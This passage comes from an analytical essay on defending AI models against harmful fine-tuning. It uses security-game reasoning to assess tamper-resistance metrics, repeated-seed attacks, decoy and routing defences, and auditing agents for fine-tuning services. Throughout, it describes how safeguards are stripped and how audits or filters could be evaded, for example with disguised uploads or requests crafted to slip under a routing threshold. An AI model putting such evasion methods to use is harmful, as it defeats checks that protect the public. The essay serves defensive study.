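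TAR comes last because its average capability was only 0.144, although its average safety was 0.917, which sounds excellent. But random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of about 0.75. A model that is wrong 91.7% of the time is doing worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to give answers in the required form. Hossain and colleagues saw the same problem in 22% of TAR's answers on MMLU-Pro. (The text of *TamperTest* gives TAR's integral as 0.161 instead of 0.145, but it comes last either way.)

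The integral also fits poorly with the attacker's payoff because it increases with the model's capability after the attack. If an attacked model has a safety score of 0.4 and its capability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the product of the two rises from 0.20 to 0.28. This counts as better resistance even though the attacker has a more useful model. A self-destruction defence that worked perfectly would score poorly because it would destroy the model's capability.

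Averaging over time is another problem because the attacker can save the model at its most useful point and ignore the rest of the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed also plot safety and capability separately for each model, and a provider would learn more from those curves than from the ranking.

### Repeated attempts

Averaging over seeds can hide a successful attack in the same way. In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A model protected by TAR resisted better than one with no safeguard, but, much as Qi and colleagues had found, the same attack succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others.

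If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.2, this gives the earlier figure of 89% for ten runs. Suppose a failed run leaves the model with 30% accuracy on hazardous questions and a successful one raises it to 65%. An attacker who makes ten attempts and keeps the best model can then expect about 61% accuracy. The average over many runs is only 37%, which makes the defence look fairly good.

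The evaluator can use the same formula to decide how many seeds to run. The last column below gives the highest success probability that is still plausible if every run fails. A probability counts as plausible here if it gives at least a 5% chance that every run fails.

| Runs | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.2 | Highest plausible p if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
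| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 10% |

Evaluators who run three seeds, a common number in this research, would miss such an attack about half the time. Even ten failures in a row don't rule out an attack that works once in four attempts. Evaluators can't run every combination of settings 30 times, so it makes sense to search widely first and then repeat the most promising attacks.

### Providers that attack their own models

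A provider can run this search before publishing the weights, often with better tools than the attacker would have. When OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI easily brought the model's refusal rate close to zero with further reinforcement learning, and the model lost little general ability. An attack success rate would have shown only that the attack worked, so OpenAI focused on how much dangerous help the model could give once it stopped refusing.

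In biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's own four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model, with browsing.

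The cybersecurity training improved results on professional-level hacking problems by no more than the margin of error, and no model could complete the attacks on simulated networks without hints. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which the training did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the attacked model had not reached "High" capability. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

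OpenAI acknowledges that a real attacker might do better. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it did not try to restore the biology text that it had filtered out of the pretraining data. It also did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

OpenAI also points out a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. Each release may add only a little to what is already available, but a series of them may reach a dangerous level.

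Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar comparison for Inkling, an open model with 975 billion weights released on July 15, 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. It concluded that Inkling did not add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores could miss.

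Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 5, 2026) announced that customers could use and fine-tune the company's next model through its own service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests were complete. Publishing weights is irreversible, so this order lets a provider withhold them if the testers find a serious problem.

### What an attack costs

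No finite search can prove that a model is safe, because the attack that works may be one that nobody tried. This objection is correct, and it applies to OpenAI's study as much as to a small academic test. However, a search can still put a price on the attacks it finds. If one run costs c and reaches a given level of harm above the capability floor with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost is

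$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose an attack on an undefended model costs $20 and always works. On the protected model, the best attack costs $60 per run and works one time in five, so the expected cost per success is $300, or 15 times as much. If the evaluator needed 40 trials to find the right settings, the search cost another $2,400, but only the first attacker has to pay for that, and anyone who copies the settings pays about $300.

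An attack that takes many attempts can be easier to detect as well as more expensive. From its test results, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking problems. A well-funded group could afford this when privately searching open-source code for weaknesses, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

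Any price found this way is an upper limit, because an evaluator may know how to break the model for $300 while somebody else knows how to do it for $30. A low price is therefore enough to reject a defence, but a high price justifies approval only if the provider can also argue that a better attacker could not break the model much more cheaply. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for cheaper attacks. For example, OpenAI's failure to produce a highly dangerous model with its own best training methods is better evidence than a failure after 40 short LoRA runs.

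The price of an attack will also tend to fall after release, as computing gets cheaper and attackers learn better methods. A provider that publishes weights therefore needs a margin large enough to last as long as people might use the model.

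## Does the provider really commit, and what does the attacker see?

A Stackelberg leader gains from moving first only if it can't undo its move and the follower knows what the move was. A provider that publishes weights meets both conditions almost perfectly, but one that runs a fine-tuning service meets neither very well. This difference affects how much the provider can gain from randomness and secrecy, and whether it can still respond after the attacker has acted.

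### Published weights

A provider can publish a better-protected version of its model at any time, but it can't recall the first one. Muhamed and colleagues point out that there is no practical way to ensure every downloaded copy gets a safety update. A website that hosts models can remove the copies it serves, or add protection before passing them on, but neither step changes the copies people already have.

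The attacker sees the provider's whole commitment, since the weights are the model, but having the weights isn't enough to know how an attack will affect them. The attacker therefore has to search for the best response by experiment, in private and as often as the attack budget allows.

Few attackers need to do this search themselves, because one attacker who beats a defence can publish the result, and anyone else can use it without knowing the defence existed. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit of public model collections that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour, with tens of millions of downloads in total. More than half came in a format suited to ordinary home computers.

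### Fine-tuning services

A provider can change its filters or training settings overnight, or close the service, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve product. An attacker can learn about the current defence only by uploading data, seeing whether the provider accepts it and questioning the finished model. Each attempt costs money and leaves a record, and what the attacker learns may be out of date by the next attempt.

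A game with simultaneous moves may describe this situation better. Korzhyk and colleagues note that attackers without insider help may not bother to study security measures that are hard to observe, such as undercover officers. But in a simultaneous game, the attacker has to work out the defence from the defender's payoffs, and they find this harder to justify than the assumption that the attacker has observed the defence. Such a game can also have several Nash equilibria, which would normally make it unclear which one the defender should prepare for. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this isn't a problem in security games, because a defender's strategy from one equilibrium also works against an attacker's strategy from any other.

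A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can put a probability on it. In the earlier example of a patrol that can protect two targets together, protecting the pair half the time gives the defender 9.5 if the attacker is watching. An attacker who isn't watching might expect constant protection and strike the worse of the two targets for the defender, who then gets −2.5. Always protecting the pair gives −2 in both cases. If q is the probability that the attacker is watching, the half-time policy is better when

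$$9.5\,q-2.5\,(1-q)>-2$$

or whenever q is above 1/24. In this example, a 5% chance of being watched is enough reason to act as a leader. The threshold would be higher in a game where the defender gained less by influencing the attacker.

### What release does to randomisation

Suppose the provider has two defences and the attacker has two attacks. Defence 1 stops only attack 1, and defence 2 stops only attack 2. The provider tosses a fair coin to choose a defence.

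| What the attacker knows | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| That the provider tossed a fair coin | 50% |
| Which defence came up | 100% |

The provider could announce the odds of its coin flip, since knowing them doesn't help the attacker, but the result has to stay secret. Publishing the weights gives the result away, because the attacker can try attack 1 on a private copy and, if it fails, try attack 2. Choosing the defence by coin flip then has no advantage over simply picking one. Giving different versions to different people would not help either, since an attacker could collect several and use the weakest.

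Most models of patrols assume that the attacker knows only how likely each target is to have a guard. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial patrolling games*, study attackers who can also see where the guard is now and use this to predict where the guard will go next. Published weights are an extreme case, since the attacker can inspect whatever defense they contain and the provider can no longer change it.

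A service can keep the result of its coin toss secret, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the service tosses once and keeps the same defence, the attacker needs 1.5 attempts on average and at most two. If it tosses again for every upload, the attacker learns nothing about the next toss from a failure, and the average rises to two. With ten defences, each vulnerable to a different one of ten attacks, the average is 5.5 attempts if the service keeps one defence and 10 if it picks again at random for every upload.

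Even then, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Randomness mostly gives the provider time, which is useful only if the provider notices the failed attempts and acts on them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security should depend only on keeping its key secret. The cipher's design tends to leak because many people have to know it, and replacing it is a lot of work. A key is short and easy to change.

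Under this principle, a provider defending against harmful fine-tuning should assume that attackers know its defence method. In a service, the provider can use the result of a random draw as the key and draw again for every upload.

A provider that publishes its weights has almost nothing that could serve this purpose. The closest thing is the unprotected original model, which Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have. If that model leaks, the provider can't replace it the way it could replace a key.

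Kim and colleagues offer a reason to assume an informed attacker, even for a service that shows its customers so little. Their argument concerns a related problem, in which a company checks the human feedback it trains a model on and some of the people supplying it may be malicious. They accept that attackers won't see the whole checking policy. But attackers can often learn parts of it, such as whose work the company tends to recheck, and even a small leak can be enough to exploit a predictable pattern. They therefore treat the informed attacker as a conservative design principle, because a policy that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions too.

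In some games, a defender who can win against an attacker with a full view can provably also win against one with a partial view. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) relies on this result. It holds because an attacker who sees more can always ignore the extra information, so seeing less never adds an option.

The theorem covers only what the defender can guarantee against every possible attack, so it does not apply when the defender relies on influencing the attacker's choice. In the patrol example, the half-time policy was worth 9.5 against an informed attacker but −2.5 against an uninformed one. Deterrence likewise works only if the attacker knows about the risk.

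### The case for planning against weaker attackers

Preparing for a perfectly informed attacker can also waste resources. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security games with limited surveillance*, call the usual assumption of perfect surveillance an important limitation of earlier work and propose a model without it. An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, add a cost for surveillance, so the attacker also has to decide when to stop watching and attack.

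The example with two defences shows how such waste could arise. Suppose defence 2 makes honest customers' models slightly worse, so the provider would like to use defence 1 for 60% of uploads. An attacker who knows this will choose attack 2 and succeed 60% of the time, up from 50% with the fair coin. An attacker who has seen only three earlier draws, and prepares for whichever defence came up more often, will succeed about 53% of the time. If the provider assumes the attacker has perfect surveillance, it will think favouring defence 1 raises the attacker's success rate by ten percentage points, when the actual increase is about three. It may then keep the even split, which gives honest customers worse models for little extra security.

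Attackers may also make poor use of what they know. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) reviews several models of attackers with bounded rationality, including some where attackers differ in how well they observe and plan, although its own model assumes a rational attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues mention that modeling an imperfect follower also makes the defender's strategy less sensitive to errors about the attacker's payoffs. Even Kim and colleagues think it worth exploring what a defender could guarantee against weaker and more realistic attackers.

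This objection seems stronger for fine-tuning services than for published weights. Many of a service's problem customers are careless or unskilled, and each has to get past the defence separately. With published weights, an amateur can download an expert's work or run an automatic tool, so the typical attacker's skill is a poor guide to the strength of the attack.

### A defence that misleads the attacker

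Some defences work only as long as the attacker draws the wrong conclusion from the model. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, built Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) to counter attacks that remove a model's refusal signal. DDO adds a second, stronger signal that also appears when a request is harmful but plays no part in refusing. A standard attack removes this decoy by mistake, so the model keeps refusing. To shape the decoy, DDO simulates the attack, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

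On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard attack succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests without DDO and 1.8% with it. Decoys pointing in random directions lowered the rate only to 72.3%, so most of the reduction came from optimising the decoys. An automatic tool that edits the weights did better against DDO, succeeding on 18.0% of requests, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. RepBend, a defence that retrains the model's internal representation of harmful requests, reduced the same tool's success rate to 1.3%.

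Muhamed and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that searches for the refusal signal again after each round, for up to eight rounds. They tested it on a version of DDO with more varied decoys, which had let through only 0.1% of requests under the standard attack. The adaptive attack raised that to 65% in the fifth round. The best of the trained defences, RepBend, let through at most 58%.

The same attack reached 73% on the undefended model, so the decoys lowered the attacker's best result by only eight points. Another version of DDO, with separately tuned settings, allowed 75%. (One model judged the answers in this test, while the figures for the standard attack are averages over three judges, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.)

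These are worst cases without a capability floor, and the attack damages the model as well as removing its refusals. Muhamed and colleagues scored the model's conversation quality from 1 to 10 after every round, which lets the table apply a floor of 7 to their results. ReFAT is a defence that trains the model to refuse even when its refusal signal is missing.

| Defence | Highest success rate in any round (%) | Highest with conversation score of at least 7 (%) |
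|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| Circuit breaking | 75 | 75 |
| DDO | 65 | 28 |
| ReFAT | 60 | No attacked model qualifies |
| RepBend | 58 | 43 |

With this floor, DDO does better than RepBend. With a floor of 6, the rates are 65% and 58% again. The conversation scores are also noisy, since the RepBend model scored higher after two rounds of attack (8.29) than before any attack (7.69). ReFAT looks strong with either floor, but it made the model less helpful to honest users. Even without an attack, the ReFAT model fully answered only 60.4% of harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model.

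DDO therefore makes the attacker accept a worse model or fewer harmful answers, which has some value. It doesn't delay the attacker much, because all eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker doesn't need to know about the decoys, since someone who noticed that the first attempt had failed and kept going would get the same result.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried simpler tricks, which did worse. When they rotated the refusal signal to a new direction, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests after the attacker measured the signal again in the defended model. An attacker who has the weights can repeat such measurements indefinitely, so any deception is hard to keep up. A decoy would probably do little against fine-tuning, because the attacker doesn't need to find the refusal signal to fine-tune the model.

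### Moving again after the upload

A service provider can repair a customer's model after training it. The attacker can't change the training in response without paying for another job. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage repair of this kind.

Before any upload, the provider makes each layer of the original model slightly stronger and then slightly weaker. Each time, it counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses. Layer l gets the score

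$$\kappa_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals when the provider multiplies the layer's weights by 1 + α and 1 − α. A positive score means that strengthening the layer produces more refusals. The provider selects the layers with the highest and lowest scores.

After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a small LoRA addition to those two layers on 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers.

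The provider then decides for each incoming request x whether to switch the addition on. It compares the model's internal activity on x, written r(x), with its activity on N harmful reference requests hᵢ and N harmless ones bᵢ:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(r(x),r(h_i)\big)-\cos\big(r(x),r(b_i)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine measures how similar two patterns of activity are. If S(x) is above zero, the request looks more like the harmful examples, and the repaired model answers it. Otherwise the customer's model answers without the repair. This routing protects honest customers. In one test, the model sorted 84.3% of news articles correctly with routing and 72.7% when the repair was always on.

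The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and uploads of 1,000 examples, with 0% to 20% of them harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell from 11.54% without a defence to 0.08% with SLDR, while accuracy on the customer's task barely changed (from 92.39% to 92.32%). When the whole upload was harmful, the share of harmful answers fell from 36.7% to 0.2%.

When the customer's training updated every weight, SLDR still kept harmful answers to 1.1%, compared with 47.7% and 51.1% for two competing defences. Routing added about 0.02 seconds to an answer that otherwise took 0.31 seconds. The choice of layers may matter less than the design suggests, because repairing the other layers instead raised harmful answers only from 0.2% to 0.9% on a Qwen model and from 0.1% to 0.2% on a Mistral model.

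The attackers in these experiments did not know about the repair. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can only submit data, and they tested ordinary mixtures of harmful and harmless examples that were not designed to get past SLDR. The near-zero results are therefore only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

They did test two kinds of disguised request, although neither was designed with SLDR in mind. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

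| Disguise | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, no defence | After fine-tuning, SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Zulu | 66.8 | 66.8 | 61.5 |
| Hand-written prompts from social media | 12.9 | 18.2 | 15.5 |

SLDR helped very little against the Zulu requests. The original model was already vulnerable to them, so fine-tuning did not cause the problem.

Routing creates its own risk because the harmful version of the model stays in service and answers every request that scores zero or below. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write requests to score below the threshold, but did not test this. They report that routing separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly on new data, but the harmless requests were news articles, which are easy to tell apart from requests for dangerous help. The attacker may also be able to influence the score through the uploaded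 data, since the provider measures the score inside a model trained partly on that data.

If a provider applied SLDR to every job and attackers found out, the repair would become part of the provider's commitment, and attackers could tailor their uploads and later requests to it. The provider would still see each upload before choosing how to respond, and it could change the repair or the routing without telling anyone.

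## How should a fine-tuning service spend a limited inspection budget?

A fine-tuning service can respond to each upload after seeing it, but it may receive far more uploads than it can afford to inspect closely. The security games used to schedule airport checkpoints can also describe audits of training data, with each kind of upload as a target.

### A proposal for auditing training data

Kim and colleagues propose this approach for a company that audits the human feedback it trains a model on. They cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of such data can noticeably change what a model writes. In their game, the company commits to an auditing policy and the attacker then chooses which data to corrupt.

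They object that ordinary filters treat detection as a fixed sorting task, which encourages attackers to produce data that falls just below the threshold. They prefer to audit partly at random, and more often when an example has a large influence on the model or a contributor behaves oddly. An audit could mean relabelling an example or checking whether several contributors agree about it. Weaker language models could do some of this work cheaply but may miss subtle corruption.

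The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its main stated difficulty is estimating the payoffs. The company would need to know how much harm each corrupted example causes, despite noisy data, contributors who work together and datasets that change over time. It would also have to plan random audits that attackers can partly observe. A fine-tuning service would also have nobody else's work to compare an upload with, because one customer supplies all of it.

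### Dividing one unit of inspection

Suppose a service sorts uploads into two categories of equal size. A harmful upload that gets through is worth 2 to the attacker in category A and 6 in category B, perhaps because customers in B can use a more capable model. If the service audits the upload, the attacker loses 2 in either category. One unit of inspection is enough to audit everything in one category, and we assume for now that an audit always catches a harmful upload.

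If the service catches a harmful upload with probability q, the attacker's expected payoff is

$$(1-q)\,g-q\,\ell$$

where g is the gain from an upload that gets through and ℓ is the loss from being caught. The service has one unit to divide and wants to make the attacker's best option as bad as possible.

| Share of A audited | Share of B audited | Attacker's payoff in A | Attacker's payoff in B |
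|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The attacker would choose B under an even split and A if the service inspected only B. The service does best by auditing one third of A and two thirds of B, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 2/3 in either category. If the service moved any inspection from one category to the other, the attacker would gain by choosing the category that lost it.

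The attacker still profits, so one unit is not enough for deterrence. The payoff formula reaches zero when

$$q=\frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

which is 1/2 in category A and 3/4 in category B. The service therefore needs 1.25 units to deter attacks in both. If an audit catches only 80% of harmful uploads, it has to audit 62.5% of A and about 94% of B, or about 1.56 units in total. Below a catch rate of 75%, it could not deter attacks in B even by auditing every upload.

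The same thresholds apply to an attacker who keeps trying until one upload gets through, because an attempt with a negative expected payoff is not worth repeating. Below the thresholds, persistence helps the attacker. With one third of A and two thirds of B audited, the attacker expects 1 from A and 2 from B, after subtracting the losses from failed attempts. The best split shifts slightly, to about 29% of A and 71% of B, and leaves the attacker with an expected payoff of about 1.17.

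### Why the catch rate is not fixed

The 80% catch rate in this example depends on the uploads as well as the audit, and the attacker chooses the uploads with the filter in mind. Suppose the audit catches 80% of openly harmful uploads but only 20% of disguised ones, and that a disguised upload in category B is worth 5 to the attacker if it gets through, instead of 6, because it works less well. If the service audits all of B, an open attack is worth −0.4 on average and a disguised one is worth 3.6, so the attacker will use the disguise. The service should therefore plan for a 20% catch rate, even if disguised uploads were rare in its past data.

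Content moderation tools are particularly easy to get around in this way because their developers built them to recognise harmful text. *GradShield* (2026) compares OpenAI's moderation scores on two ordinary datasets and three harmful ones. The scores did not clearly separate the milder of the two openly harmful sets from the ordinary data, and they failed completely on the third harmful set, whose examples contain no openly harmful content. GradShield instead scores each example by how harmful it is to train on, and these scores were generally higher for all three harmful sets than for the ordinary ones. This is a better measure, but an attacker who knew about it could look for harmful data that scores low.

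According to *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), a defence that looks only for individual harmful examples cannot reliably prevent harmful fine-tuning, because an upload can do harm as a whole even if every example in it is harmless.

### What services check now

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes how the company tests a finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Honest customers need this information to correct their data, but it also helps an attacker plan another attempt.

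In its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models from the GPT-4 family, Microsoft checks both the training data and the trained model. Before training, it scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the model gives harmful answers too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The survey by Li and colleagues offers some support for checking at both stages. In their tests on small models, a defence at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks aimed at another.

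These automatic checks apply to every job, so a service doesn't have to divide a budget among uploads, but it still has to divide its test questions among categories. Kim and colleagues propose a similar game for assigning reviewers to fields such as coding, medicine and law. In their game, a field with rare but very harmful failures may deserve more attention than one with frequent small errors.

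An attacker who is caught may lose very little. Microsoft does not charge for a job that it blocks at either stage. This is fair to honest customers, but it means a blocked attacker loses little besides time unless the company also closes the account. Even a full charge may not matter much, since the attack Stanford HAI described cost 20 cents. If an attacker gains 6 by succeeding and loses only 0.1 by failing, the service has to catch more than 98% of harmful uploads to deter the attack. Closing accounts or reporting customers to the police could therefore deter attackers more than a somewhat better filter would.

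Such penalties are risky when the checks make mistakes. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset for planning data analysis passed OpenAI's test and later failed it with the same settings. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected an upload as unsafe although its public moderation model had flagged none of the examples. These are individual complaints about data that outsiders can't inspect, and the second customer may have run into a stricter check. They still illustrate a tradeoff, since hiding the reasons for a rejection hinders honest customers as well as attackers.

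OpenAI's wind-down of its fine-tuning service also limits who can attack it. Since May 7, 2026, OpenAI has accepted no training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. These restrictions prevent a blocked attacker from starting again with a new account, though OpenAI does not present them as a safety measure.

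Other services remain open. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how to fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Microsoft (2026) was still publishing advice on fine-tuning in April. Thinking Machines Lab offers fine-tuning through its platform, Tinker. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies both to Tinker customers and to people who download the weights, but the company can inspect only what happens on Tinker.

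### Auditing the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough inspection in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the uploaded dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to investigate the job as a human auditor might. It could read examples, have other models summarise the entire dataset, question both models and run code. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. The service would choose a cutoff and treat every job at or above it as an attack.

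Reading the dataset helps the agent decide what to test. Many fine-tuned models in the study looked fairly safe when asked ordinary harmful questions, and became harmful only when a request followed a pattern from the training data. An agent that has read the data can try such patterns, which a provider will miss if it always runs the same safety test.

The study covered eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, and the agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. Egler and colleagues had trained all the models through OpenAI's service, so all eight attacks had got past the checks the company used at the time. The table shows the percentage of audits of harmful jobs that detected the attack, at three false-alarm rates.

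| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test of the finished model | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, almost three times as many as the standard safety test. But there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs per set of tools, so 1% is a single false alarm. With a cutoff strict enough to avoid it, the agent would catch only 6.2%. The version with fewer tools and an adapted safety test is much less sensitive to the cutoff. The audits also used only five harmless jobs, which is too few to predict how often the agent would falsely accuse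 real customers.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. With enough tools, the agent could also get around the safety training of a model that nobody had attacked. The right verdict in such cases is unclear, because the customer is innocent but the model may be less safe than before.

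In the example with two categories, with a catch rate of 56.2%, the service could deter attacks in A by auditing 89% of uploads there. In B, an attacker would expect a payoff of 1.5 even if the service audited every upload. To deter that attacker without a better audit, the service would have to raise the attacker's loss when caught from 2 to about 4.7.

These calculations favor the service, because 56.2% is an average over eight attacks and a real attacker would choose one that the agent usually misses. The agent caught every attack in at least some audits. It did worst when the training data consisted of number sequences written by a misaligned model, though Egler and colleagues consider this attack less likely in practice because the attacker may need a misaligned model of the same design. They also tried unsuccessfully to distract the agent with misleading data, but expect that a more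 skilled attacker might succeed.

A service can spend more on each audit instead of auditing more jobs. When Egler and colleagues had ten agents examine the same job and another agent review their findings, the catch rate at 1% false alarms rose from 20.3% for a single audit to 50.7%. The agents used only the training data and questions to the models. Single audits of ten harmful jobs would catch about two on average, more than a group review of one job would. But in this example, single audits wouldn't deter attacks in either category even if the service audited every upload, because a 20.3% catch rate is below the threshold in both. With group review, auditing 99% of uploads in A would be just enough to deter attacks there.

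False alarms also limit what the service can do with a positive result. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are malicious. An audit that catches 56.2% of malicious uploads and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag about 56 malicious uploads and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in nineteen would be correct. Closing every flagged account would punish far more honest customers than attackers. The service could afford to have people review the flagged uploads, since there would be about 1,055 of them instead of 100,000, and it could reserve its harshest penalties for the cases they confirm.

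Newer models would probably audit better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. But attackers can use them too, so the advantage may not last.

### Learning from the attacks it finds

Each attack an audit uncovers can also improve later checks. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when this discovery and repair is enough. Their model concerns AI systems in general, but it fits a fine-tuning service fairly well.

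They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks. In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being discovered, and the defender repairs whatever it discovers. If repairs always work and never wear off, the defender has closed every attack with probability at least 1 − δ after

$$t\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery, 199 rounds are enough to be 95% sure.

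A defender needs far fewer rounds of testing if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose it tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. Repairing them all one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair stops every attack in a family, it takes about 29. A service that has caught a harmful upload should therefore look for what similar uploads have in common, because blocking only that exact dataset helps very little.

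The result only partly holds when the list of attacks keeps growing. The defender may eventually block each attack, but at any given moment some other attack is still open. A growing list seems more realistic for fine-tuning, because uploads can vary almost without limit. The requirement that repairs last is also hard to meet, since a service that relaxes a filter to reduce false alarms may let an old attack back in.

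### Paying for discovery and repair

Majumdar and Chavan then model the budget decision as a Stackelberg game. The defender pays for a discovery rate m, which determines how quickly it finds a weakness, and a repair rate μ, which determines how quickly it ends a successful attack. A fine-tuning service could raise m by auditing jobs before deployment, and μ by monitoring customised models and withdrawing harmful ones. The attacker sees both rates and then chooses an effort level a.

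The two sides race to find the same weakness. With search productivity r, the attacker finds it at rate ra and wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). A successful attack lasts 1/μ units of time on average and brings the attacker a benefit of v per unit of time. If each unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected payoff is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-c\,a$$

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c per unit, and further effort brings in less. The attacker therefore stays out whenever

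$$m\,\mu\ \ge\ \frac{vr}{c}$$

If the product is below this threshold, the probability of a successful attack is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{vr/c}}$$

For example, with v = 100, r = 0.5 and c = 10, the threshold is 5. If the defender's discovery rate is 1 and its repair rate is 2, their product is 2, which is below the threshold, so the attacker goes ahead and succeeds with probability 0.37. Swapping the two rates would leave this probability the same but lengthen the average successful attack from 0.5 to 1 unit of time.

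Better discovery can at first make an attacker try harder, because succeeding before discovery takes more effort, but the probability of a successful attack still falls. A service that judged its audits only by the number of attempted attacks could therefore think the audits were making things worse.

Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. Suppose the defender starts with both rates at 1, pays 5 for each extra unit of discovery and 4 for each extra unit of repair, and loses 20 per unit of time during a successful attack. With the same attacker as before, three of its options are:

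| Choice | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a successful attack | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 1 | 1 | 55% | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Faster repair | 1 | 2 | 37% | 4 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2 | 2.5 | 0% | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Deterrence costs the defender about as much as doing nothing. Faster repair is much better, and a repair rate of 2 is close to the best available at these prices. These comparisons count only the defender's own costs, and a provider that ignores harm to the public will accept more attacks than society would want.

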